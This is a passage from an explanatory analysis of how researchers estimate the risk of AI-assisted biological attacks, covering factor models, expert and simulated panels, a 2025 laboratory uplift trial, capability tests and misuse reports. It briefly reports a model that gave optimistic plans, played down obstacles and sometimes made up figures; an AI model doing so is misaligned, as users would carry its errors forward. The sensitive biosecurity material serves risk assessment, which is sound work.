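Oddly, reaching the planning threshold changes none of the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI would help people at this stage, but that easier laboratory work would also bring less capable people to it, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. The whole rise in risk therefore comes from laboratory success and from people's willingness to try. Making Righetti's changes one at a time shows how much each adds:

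| Change, added to those above it | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success doubles for biology doctorates and rises tenfold for everyone else | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.14% |

The trial result alone would roughly triple the risk. The rest of the increase depends on assumptions about people the trial did not test and about how many more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI worked. The assumption about additional attempts accounts for almost half of the total increase. It is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at, but no laboratory trial can test it.

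The two effects also reinforce each other. Righetti calculates that raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% would by itself leave the annual toll below 10,000 deaths. Raising their willingness to one in a million would by itself leave it below 33,000. Doing both would raise it above 100,000.

A third threshold, "Virus Discovery", would be met if experts using AI produced a design that most of a government-appointed panel considered comparable to COVID-19. Righetti then raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. The annual risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but median annual deaths rise to about 50,000. This threshold represents the ceiling of harm described in the first section, which in this model affects deaths more than the chance of an epidemic.

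### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti started from American degree statistics, adjusted for older graduates' outdated skills, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a global figure.

Estimates of laboratory success are much less certain. In an earlier study, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for biology doctorates. Righetti also looked at similar kinds of events with better records, such as errors in surgery, which suggested 13% for biology doctorates but only 0.02% for graduates. The final 1% and 20% are Righetti's own judgement after weighing all of this.

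The estimate for graduates depends heavily on persistence. Righetti uses terrorism cases, the survey, and data on diets and gym membership to estimate that only about a third of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Yet the survey answers imply that 63% of graduates' successes would come from those willing to spend at least a year. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people succeed in the first three to six months, before most of them give up. An AI that shortened the work from three years to two might add almost nothing to this risk.

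To estimate the share of attempts that would not be stopped, Righetti looked at success rates for several kinds of crime. A database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 48 by individuals seeking biological agents, and ten of those succeeded. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists worked. The success rates range from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends on which crime seems most similar.

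Willingness to try is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti counted about two past cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might have pursued an epidemic weapon, or roughly 0.01 per million people a year. Attempts on American presidents gave a rate of about 0.1 per million. The value for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two. The record of past cases is also incomplete, because police may foil a plot without publicising it. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over thirty times the recorded rate.

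Righetti bases the 20% chance of an epidemic after a release largely on private conversations with experts, and leaves out much of the detail for security reasons. Righetti gave little weight to survey answers on a related question because respondents were split between those near "almost certainly" and those near "almost certainly not". The estimated death toll is based on the history of natural epidemics.

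These sources explain why the baseline's 90% interval is so wide, from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti estimates that 0.03 to 3 per million people with biology doctorates would be willing to attack, a hundredfold range. The estimates of how many people hold these doctorates and how likely they are to succeed in the laboratory each span a tenfold range. If these inputs vary independently, the probability of an attack by this group has about a three-hundredfold range. Knowing the exact laboratory success rate would reduce that to about 190-fold, while knowing the exact willingness would reduce it to about thirtyfold. Laboratory trials are valuable, but most of the uncertainty is about intentions, which intelligence agencies may know more about than scientists do. Expected deaths are even more uncertain, because the possible toll of an epidemic also varies a hundredfold.

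### What the reviewers estimated

Righetti then asked six experts and five superforecasters to review the model in the spring of 2025. They read a draft, gave a range for each input, saw the estimate the model produced from their answers, and could then override it with an overall judgement.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
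| Six experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The main figures are medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The reviewers expected AI to have a somewhat smaller effect than Righetti did. They thought it would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. One reviewer considered raising the estimate of people's willingness to try but decided this would be too speculative, and two others made a similar point. Without that increase, the calculation above gives 0.69%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%.

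The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own. Righetti accepted this risk of anchoring in exchange for better-informed answers. On some inputs, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap, so either at least one range in each pair is wrong or the reviewers understood the question differently.

### From test scores to risk

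Righetti's method estimates the risk for one imagined result. If a trial found that AI helped an extra 4% of graduates instead of 10%, somebody would have to work out new inputs. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI want a method that can turn a new AI model's test scores into a new risk estimate.

The researchers first choose specific scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The inputs for each scenario are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They estimate what each input would be without AI, then choose a relevant test of AI ability for each one and rank the test's tasks from easiest to hardest.

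Experts connect the test to the risk by estimating the input for different levels of AI ability. They take about five tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimate what the input would be if attackers had an AI system that could do everything up to that task and nothing much harder. For example, they might estimate that 1% of novices would succeed with an AI that could do only the easiest task, 3% with one that reached the middle task, and 10% with one that could do the hardest. When a new model reaches the middle task, analysts enter 3%. For a model between two tasks, they use a value between the two estimates.

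A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' ranges. Each run uses values from only one expert, to avoid mixing one person's pessimism about skill with another's optimism about the police. The simulation produces a range for the total harm, which decision-makers can compare with a limit.

Murray and colleagues tested whether their reviewers were paying attention by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data.

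Anterola and colleagues argue that the method would be harder to apply to biology than to cyberattacks, because cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws, while biologists would have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Anterola and colleagues want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, because someone who can interpret an AI test may not know whether an attack scenario is realistic.

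Finding a suitable test would also be difficult. The method needs a test that the best models have not yet mastered, which rules out many existing biology tests. Murray and colleagues also avoid tests made up of many small questions, which seems to exclude the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Language models as experts

A scenario in SaferAI's method may have dozens of inputs, each estimated at five levels of AI ability and in two rounds. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) recruited nine experts for the companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and report that the process takes weeks or months. A newer AI model may be released before the estimates are finished.

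Murray and colleagues therefore tried using a language model in place of the experts. They gave it five invented profiles of cybersecurity specialists, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies. For each profile, the model analysed the test task, proposed a range, checked for overconfidence and gave an estimate with reasons. The researchers then averaged the five estimates.

The simulated panel passed several checks. Its estimates of risk rose with the difficulty of the tasks and responded sensibly when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Its estimates of the effect of the same AI systems, based on two different tests, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Its trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. However, its estimates of the amount of harm differed from the humans' because it rated good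 scores on one of the tests as less likely to translate into real attacks.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops the idea further and focuses on how to evaluate such panels. It cites an earlier experiment in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were higher overall. Averaging over more simulated experts would not correct a bias they all share.

Consistency is a weak test of accuracy, especially when all five profiles run on the same language model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They propose publishing predictions for experiments on AI uplift before the results are known, which would test both human and simulated panels. Until then, simulated experts seem most useful for finding the inputs that most affect the estimate, so that analysts can reserve human experts' limited time for those.

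### Attackers adapt

Unlike reactor parts, attackers look for the weakest point in a safety system. If a new safeguard blocks one route, some will try another, and if AI makes a biological attack easier, people who would have used a bomb may switch to a biological weapon. As Righetti notes, specialists have long disputed whether this type of calculation suits terrorism at all.

A factor model can include such responses if the modeler thinks of them. Righetti, for example, assumes attackers are more willing when AI raises their chance of success. But the model leaves out alternative routes, so it would exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard that merely diverts attackers. It also deliberately leaves out defenders' responses, because Righetti wanted to estimate the danger before any new protection and so show how much protection would help.

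### The factors depend on each other

Multiplying averages can give badly wrong answers when the same people tend to succeed at every stage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graduates are unusually capable. Each of the 100 has a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and an 80% chance of not being stopped. The other 900 have no chance in the laboratory and a 20% chance of not being stopped. Overall, 1% succeed in the laboratory and 26% would not be stopped, so multiplication gives 0.26%. But the ten who succeed in the laboratory all come from the capable group, and eight of them would not be stopped, so the correct answer is 0.8%, about three times as high.

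Righetti recognises the problem and defines O as the share not stopped *among those who succeed in the laboratory*. The report's text gives this as a reason to raise the figure for less-trained people from about 20% to 50%, but its tables use 26%. With 50%, the calculation gives 0.2% at baseline and 2.0% with AI. One reviewer could not separate the two stages because "they are too intertwined".

A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, handles this better. An attacker's skill can appear once in the diagram and affect every later step. Jackson and colleagues count this among the main advantages of such networks, but warn that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them. If a step depends on three yes-or-no conditions, someone has to estimate its probability for each of the eight combinations. Murray and colleagues use a simplified network and admit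 that it omits an important link, which is that more people may try an attack when it is more likely to succeed.

### Errors multiply

If an analyst sets five factors at half their true values, their product is 32 times too low. If each factor is instead typically too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five.

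One such bias is the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so the more steps they estimate, the lower the overall probability falls. Someone who thinks a plan has an even chance of working may divide it into six steps and cautiously give each 80%, which makes the overall probability only 26%. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and let them override the model's answer. Several did, though the model generally remained a good approximation to their final judgements. One reviewer complained that the process would compound errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

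A single overall guess avoids multiplication, but its errors are hidden. Murray and colleagues split a step when experts can estimate its parts more easily than the whole. They leave it whole when there are good data on the overall result, or when experts asked about the parts would imagine different routes.

History provides only a loose check on the result. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks limits how high the risk can be. If the annual chance of an epidemic were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 years, so the record is strong evidence against a baseline that high. But at 1% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing none, so the record is barely any help in distinguishing 1% from 0.15%.

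### Missing routes

Righetti's model leaves out states, accidents, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, would not count because more than five members worked on them. Righetti therefore suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

Adding more scenarios helps, but no list is complete. Murray and colleagues could have used a "leak" term to account for routes nobody has listed, but they set it to zero for simplicity. They also say that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme outcomes, and recommend modelling those separately.

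Leaving out routes makes the estimated total too low, and it can also exaggerate the proportional effect of AI. In Righetti's figures, the annual risk from the modelled route rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. If the missing routes together add a 1% annual risk that AI does not affect, the total rises from 1.15% to 2.05%, which is less than double. The increase is 0.9 percentage points in both cases. If AI also helps attackers on the missing routes, the true increase is larger.

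## How the forecasts fared against measured results

If the next ten years pass without a human-caused epidemic, we will learn very little about which forecast of one was right. Take two people who put the annual risk at 0.3% and 1.5%, the experts' two medians in the 2025 survey. On their own figures, the chances of ten years with no epidemic are

0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97.0% and 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86.0%.

Dividing the first by the second gives 1.13, so ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would end the decade giving the lower one a 53% chance of being right, and would need about 190 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured it by ten to one. An epidemic would be stronger evidence for the higher estimate, because it is nearly five times as likely at 1.5%.

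Even a forecast with much higher probabilities is hard to judge from one outcome. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 national security experts for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. On average they gave a 33% chance of a major biological attack somewhere in the world within ten years. By 2015 there had been none. People had posted the toxin ricin to American politicians in 2013, but nobody died, and few readers would call that a major attack. The experts were probably too alarmed, but their forecast still implied a 67% chance of no attack. A 5% forecast would have given that outcome a 95% chance, which is only 1.4 times as high.

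Researchers learn more from forecasts of what AI can do, or what people can do with it, when the questions resolve within months. Forecasters have been tested this way twice on AI and biology. They underestimated AI in the first test and overestimated it in the second.

### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and failing experiments, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The test is hard even for virologists, who averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties.

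Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey predicted when AI would match the best of five teams, a higher bar than matching the average virologist. Most expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was at least five years too late.

The experts probably forecast more than one capability too late. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the institute thinks AI had also reached another of them, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in early 2025 would have been late on both, so the two misses are weaker evidence than two independent errors would be.

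Scores have since risen so high that the test is now of little use for judging whether AI outperforms experts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model to describe its testing, gives a score of 58%, against the experts' 22%. Small gaps between current models mean little, since Mythos 5 beats Opus 5 by four points on Anthropic's updated version of the test but loses by three on the older version.

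### A trial with 153 beginners

The second check was the randomised trial described in the first section. Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in the summer of 2025.

For eight weeks, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician's program then assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

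Staff told participants what to achieve but gave them no protocols or instruction on the equipment. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks were considered core. These were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later.

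That measure was the share who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among people who stayed to the end | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no visible difference to the main result. It seems to have helped with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The gap on this task just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the analysis included everyone who started the trial. The gap was significant among those who stayed to the end, but that comparison is less trustworthy because the people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

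Hong and colleagues also broke the four tasks after the initial pipetting exercise into 22 smaller steps. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for all but the final step of assembling DNA. AI access barely affected the number who finished, but it may still matter for a patient attacker, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

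### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than their pilot work had suggested. They calculate that, with success this rare, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

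The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. To get a more precise answer, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

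The trial's result is more decisive in percentage points than as a ratio. A standard calculation from the same nine successes puts the most AI could have added to the success rate at about seven points, which rules out the kind of jump that worried people most. Righetti's threshold for an AI "lab coach" is a gain of ten points, though among science and engineering graduates over three months. If that threshold is a fair guide to danger, the models of mid-2025 fell short of it.

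The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, as any such trial must. They also let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project, and made some tasks simpler than they would be in reality.

### Where the forecasters went wrong

While the trial was still unpublished, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results.

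| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Every group's median was too high, but the forecasts for people with AI were further off. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, about nine of the 76 people would have been expected to finish, and five or fewer would have done so by chance about 9% of the time. That forecast was a little high and perhaps unlucky. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people would have been expected to finish. Only four did, a gap that luck can't plausibly explain.

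The forecasters also expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, about twice the upper limit of the trial's interval. But their forecast ratio of 2.3 between the success rates with and without AI lies inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore refuted their forecast of how many beginners would succeed with AI, but did not rule out that AI doubles a small chance of success.

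The institute concludes that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they were learning it. But they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, which was closer to the result than the superforecasters' estimate. Virologists may therefore be poor judges of how many beginners can do laboratory work without being poor judges of how much a chatbot helps. None of the differences between the groups reached statistical significance, and the institute warns against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

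The two panels erred in opposite directions, so their errors don't show whether future forecasts should be raised or lowered. The 2025 panel expected AI's knowledge to advance much more slowly than it did. The later panel, made up of different people, greatly overestimated what beginners would achieve with that knowledge. The second group may have heard about the impressive test scores of spring 2025 and assumed that laboratory success would follow. A forecaster who responded to the first error by raising every estimate would have done worse on the second question.

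### How the results moved estimates of risk

The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. This fall is small, no bigger than the difference made by counting a slightly different group of forecasters. The survey's text gives the median before they saw the results as 0.3%, based on the 65 people who answered both surveys, while one of its charts gives it as 0.2%, based on all 77 who answered the first.

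The Forecasting Research Institute also identified the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% in the first survey to 0.10% in the second. They were less worried than the others in both surveys, but they disagreed widely in the first, where the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Accurate predictions about beginners in a laboratory also don't guarantee accurate predictions about terrorists.

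Participants lowered their forecasts of beginners' ability to make a virus much more than their forecasts of the risk of an outbreak. This is reasonable if beginners contribute little to that risk. In Righetti's model, for example, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and the trial included nobody with that training.

The institute then asked what participants would think if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result.

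| Share of the AI group completing the core tasks | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

On these figures, a tenfold rise in beginners' success would raise the risk a little more than fourfold. The figure in the last row is close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier survey gave for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to do a difficult laboratory task. It is mildly reassuring about the method that two panels gave similar answers to similar questions, though this does not show that either figure is right.

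The participants did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one, or about five people and eight or nine people in a group of 77. A single trial of that size could not distinguish these forecasts, because chance could easily turn an expected five successes into two or eight. But it could show that 7% was too low if the true rate had risen to 25%, since about 19 people would then finish. The panel may have overcorrected again. After being surprised by how little AI helped in 2025, they predicted almost no improvement for a year in which the models improved a great deal.

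### Why high test scores did not help beginners more

Experts write the questions in a test like this one, in technical language, and include the details that matter. A beginner with a failing experiment often does not know which details matter and so asks the model a worse question. The beginner is also less able to notice a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up, and may spend a week on the one bad suggestion in five that an expert can ignore.

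The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Those with AI used it regularly, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped the model identify what was wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Some manual skills are probably easier to learn from a video than from a written description.

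In the cell-growing task, participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Hong and colleagues suggest that using AI well may take skills that participants did not pick up in four hours of training or eight weeks of practice. If so, the trial understates what more practised users could have achieved with the same models. Righetti, who worked on the trial, makes a similar point for METR and adds that other people may take months to build the tools that make a new model most useful.

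Tacit knowledge is the other common explanation, and on this point the trial is less reassuring than its headline result. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of those with only the internet managed it anyway, which supports the view of Jia and colleagues that inexperience is a weak defence. The later tasks were harder, and at least one of them depended heavily on getting the right advice.

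### Bad advice and better models

To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose which of the available materials would fit together, which they could do entirely at a computer. Language models ought to be good at this. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and chat records to see how often the models got it right.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The reviewers counted only 29 who began their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

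So bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, kept people from succeeding. If a better model had put all 60 on the right path and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, since the people who found the right approach in 2025 were probably more able than the rest, and those 25 would still have had to complete the other core tasks. But the calculation shows how better AI could noticeably change the trial's results without any change in manual skill.

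The 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. Their evidence comes from a computer-based part of one task, so it supports a higher forecast for the next trial but doesn't show how much higher. A forecaster who still forecasts 7% for the AI group should at least explain why better advice would not matter.

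### Tests of the 2026 models

Most of the public evidence about newer models comes from planning exercises and expert reviews that their developers organised. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those working without AI earned 27% of the available marks, while those using an agent version of the model earned 68%. The protocols written with the model still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. The improvement is large, but a protocol with four critical failures will not work unless somebody catches them.

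The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 saw the same weakness. The model gave users optimistic plans, played down practical obstacles until challenged, and sometimes made up figures. Anthropic found that people who knew how to question the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward. The 2025 trial had suggested this gap between experts and beginners a year before the model's release. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

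In another exercise, five teams used the same model to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease, with 16 hours to do it. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had more general biologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. AI seems to have made up for much of the missing expertise. However, all the teams had the model, so the size of the gap without it is unknown, and everyone involved already had a doctorate.

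Participants are often more impressed by AI's help than the graders are. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for Anthropic's next model, in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought their task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. No report in that exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 2025 trial gives a good reason to trust the graders here, because the people without AI became steadily more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

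Anthropic's conclusions have shifted more than these results have. It distinguishes two levels of danger. The first is help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and the second is help that could replace the rare specialists needed to make new ones. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the first level, though it did so for Mythos 5.1 as a precaution because it found it hard to tell whether the model had. It judges that none of its models has reached the second level. But the system card for the earlier Mythos 5 calls this judgement much less clear than before, and Anthropic believes that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

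People outside Anthropic cannot easily check such judgements. Mowshowitz agrees that the newest model has not reached the second level, but wants to know what score would have changed the verdict, and doubts that the company's methods would detect a dangerous model in advance. A threshold without a stated score is hard to check, as is a forecast without resolution criteria. Reviewers from the group MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

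Developers are also trying to design tests that a model cannot pass by recalling what it has read. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, the model can carry out alone. If automated equipment takes over the manual work, tests of this second kind may become more important than trials with beginners, because a person's lack of skill would then be less of an obstacle.

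For now, a laboratory trial is the best way to find out what people can do with AI. In the METR article, Righetti proposes running one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, while the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million to create. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Trials will always lag behind the models, but the next one would have a baseline that the first lacked. We now know that about one beginner in fifteen can do this work with the internet alone, whereas the virologists had estimated almost one in three.

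### Reports of misuse

Laboratory trials recruit people who mean no harm, so they cannot show how many people would try to misuse AI. Records of how people use AI could help answer that question. The five biology cases mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The company knows of no other firm that has published such evidence about its own platform.

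AI's contribution to the scientists' work varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, planning and writing. In another case, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, which have stricter safeguards on biology.

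Experts disagree more about what the cases mean than about what happened. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that one cannot tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. All of the research concerned diseases that already circulate and that public health researchers have good reason to study. Some of the scientists had hidden their identity or location, which could be a sign of secret weapons work, but could equally mean that they lived in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service and wanted the best tool for their careers.

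These cases should therefore change a forecast of attacks very little. They show that capable scientists want AI's help with research that could be misused, which matters for estimates of how much AI might assist experts. But Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable and published no comparable count for earlier years, so nobody can tell from them how common such use is or whether it is growing. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", the company found about 35 biological research efforts and described most of them as ordinary civilian science. A yearly count made in the same way, with the share of efforts that independent reviewers considered worrying, would give forecasters figures to predict and then check.

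## Comparing estimates that measure different things

Three well-known estimates of biological risk are all about 3%, but they cover different events and periods. In the 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, which compounds to 3.0% over ten years. In the institute's 2022 tournament, specialists in biological risk gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century at 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

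The estimates agree by coincidence, since they cover different outcomes over periods ranging from a decade to a century. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 8,000 times the threshold in the 2025 survey. Ord's estimate is for an even worse outcome, an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Two newer studies add to the confusion because they cover AI risks in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the Delphi study covered by Axios, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. One of those kinds combines weapons with cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026,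 it asked them about major risks.

Where a row of the table has two figures, they follow the order of the groups or conditions. All figures are medians except Ord's and Righetti's own estimates and the Delphi study's averages.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | To 2120 | None | 3.3% |
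| 2022 tournament, in Williams | 7 experts; 73 superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | To 2100 | None | 3%; 0.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | None; AI matches top virologists | 0.3%; 1.5% |
| Righetti, 2025 | The author | Epidemic from an attack by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | One year | Without AI help; with it | 0.15%; 1.05% |
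| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 84 of the 272 experts | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | To September 2030 | Business as usual; mitigations | 21%; 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 65 experts and superforecasters | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | After the laboratory trial | 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | Slow AI progress; rapid | 2%; 10% |
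| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI-driven event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | None | 62%; 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Experts | AI reaches the capabilities in the survey | Open | None | Mostly 2030–2040 |

The last row gives dates instead of probabilities, and it is the only row about what AI will be able to do rather than the harm that might follow.

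### What the 12% covers

The 12% that Axios reported is the Delphi figure for a mitigation scenario, in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Under business as usual, the experts' average was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. Axios also reported that the chances exceed 20% without mitigation, but business as usual still includes the safeguards that companies and governments had in late 2025 and assumes only that nobody adds more.

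Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly to avoid influencing the answers. One expert may therefore have pictured mandatory screening of DNA orders and another a voluntary code of conduct, so the fall from 21% to 12% is not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

To give their answers, the experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome could count as catastrophic in any of ten areas. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a power failure across several countries or a total surveillance state would qualify. And the experts gave one answer for malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Two invented experts show what this can hide:

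| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 15% | 5% |
| Biological weapon | 1% | 14% |
| Any other weapon | 6% | 3% |
| At least one of these | 21% | 21% |

The totals assume that the three dangers are independent. Expert B's probability for biological weapons is fourteen times expert A's, but both would have given Saeri and colleagues the same answer. The study provides no way to tell how many of its experts resemble A or B, so no part of the 21% or the 12% can be used as a probability for biological weapons.

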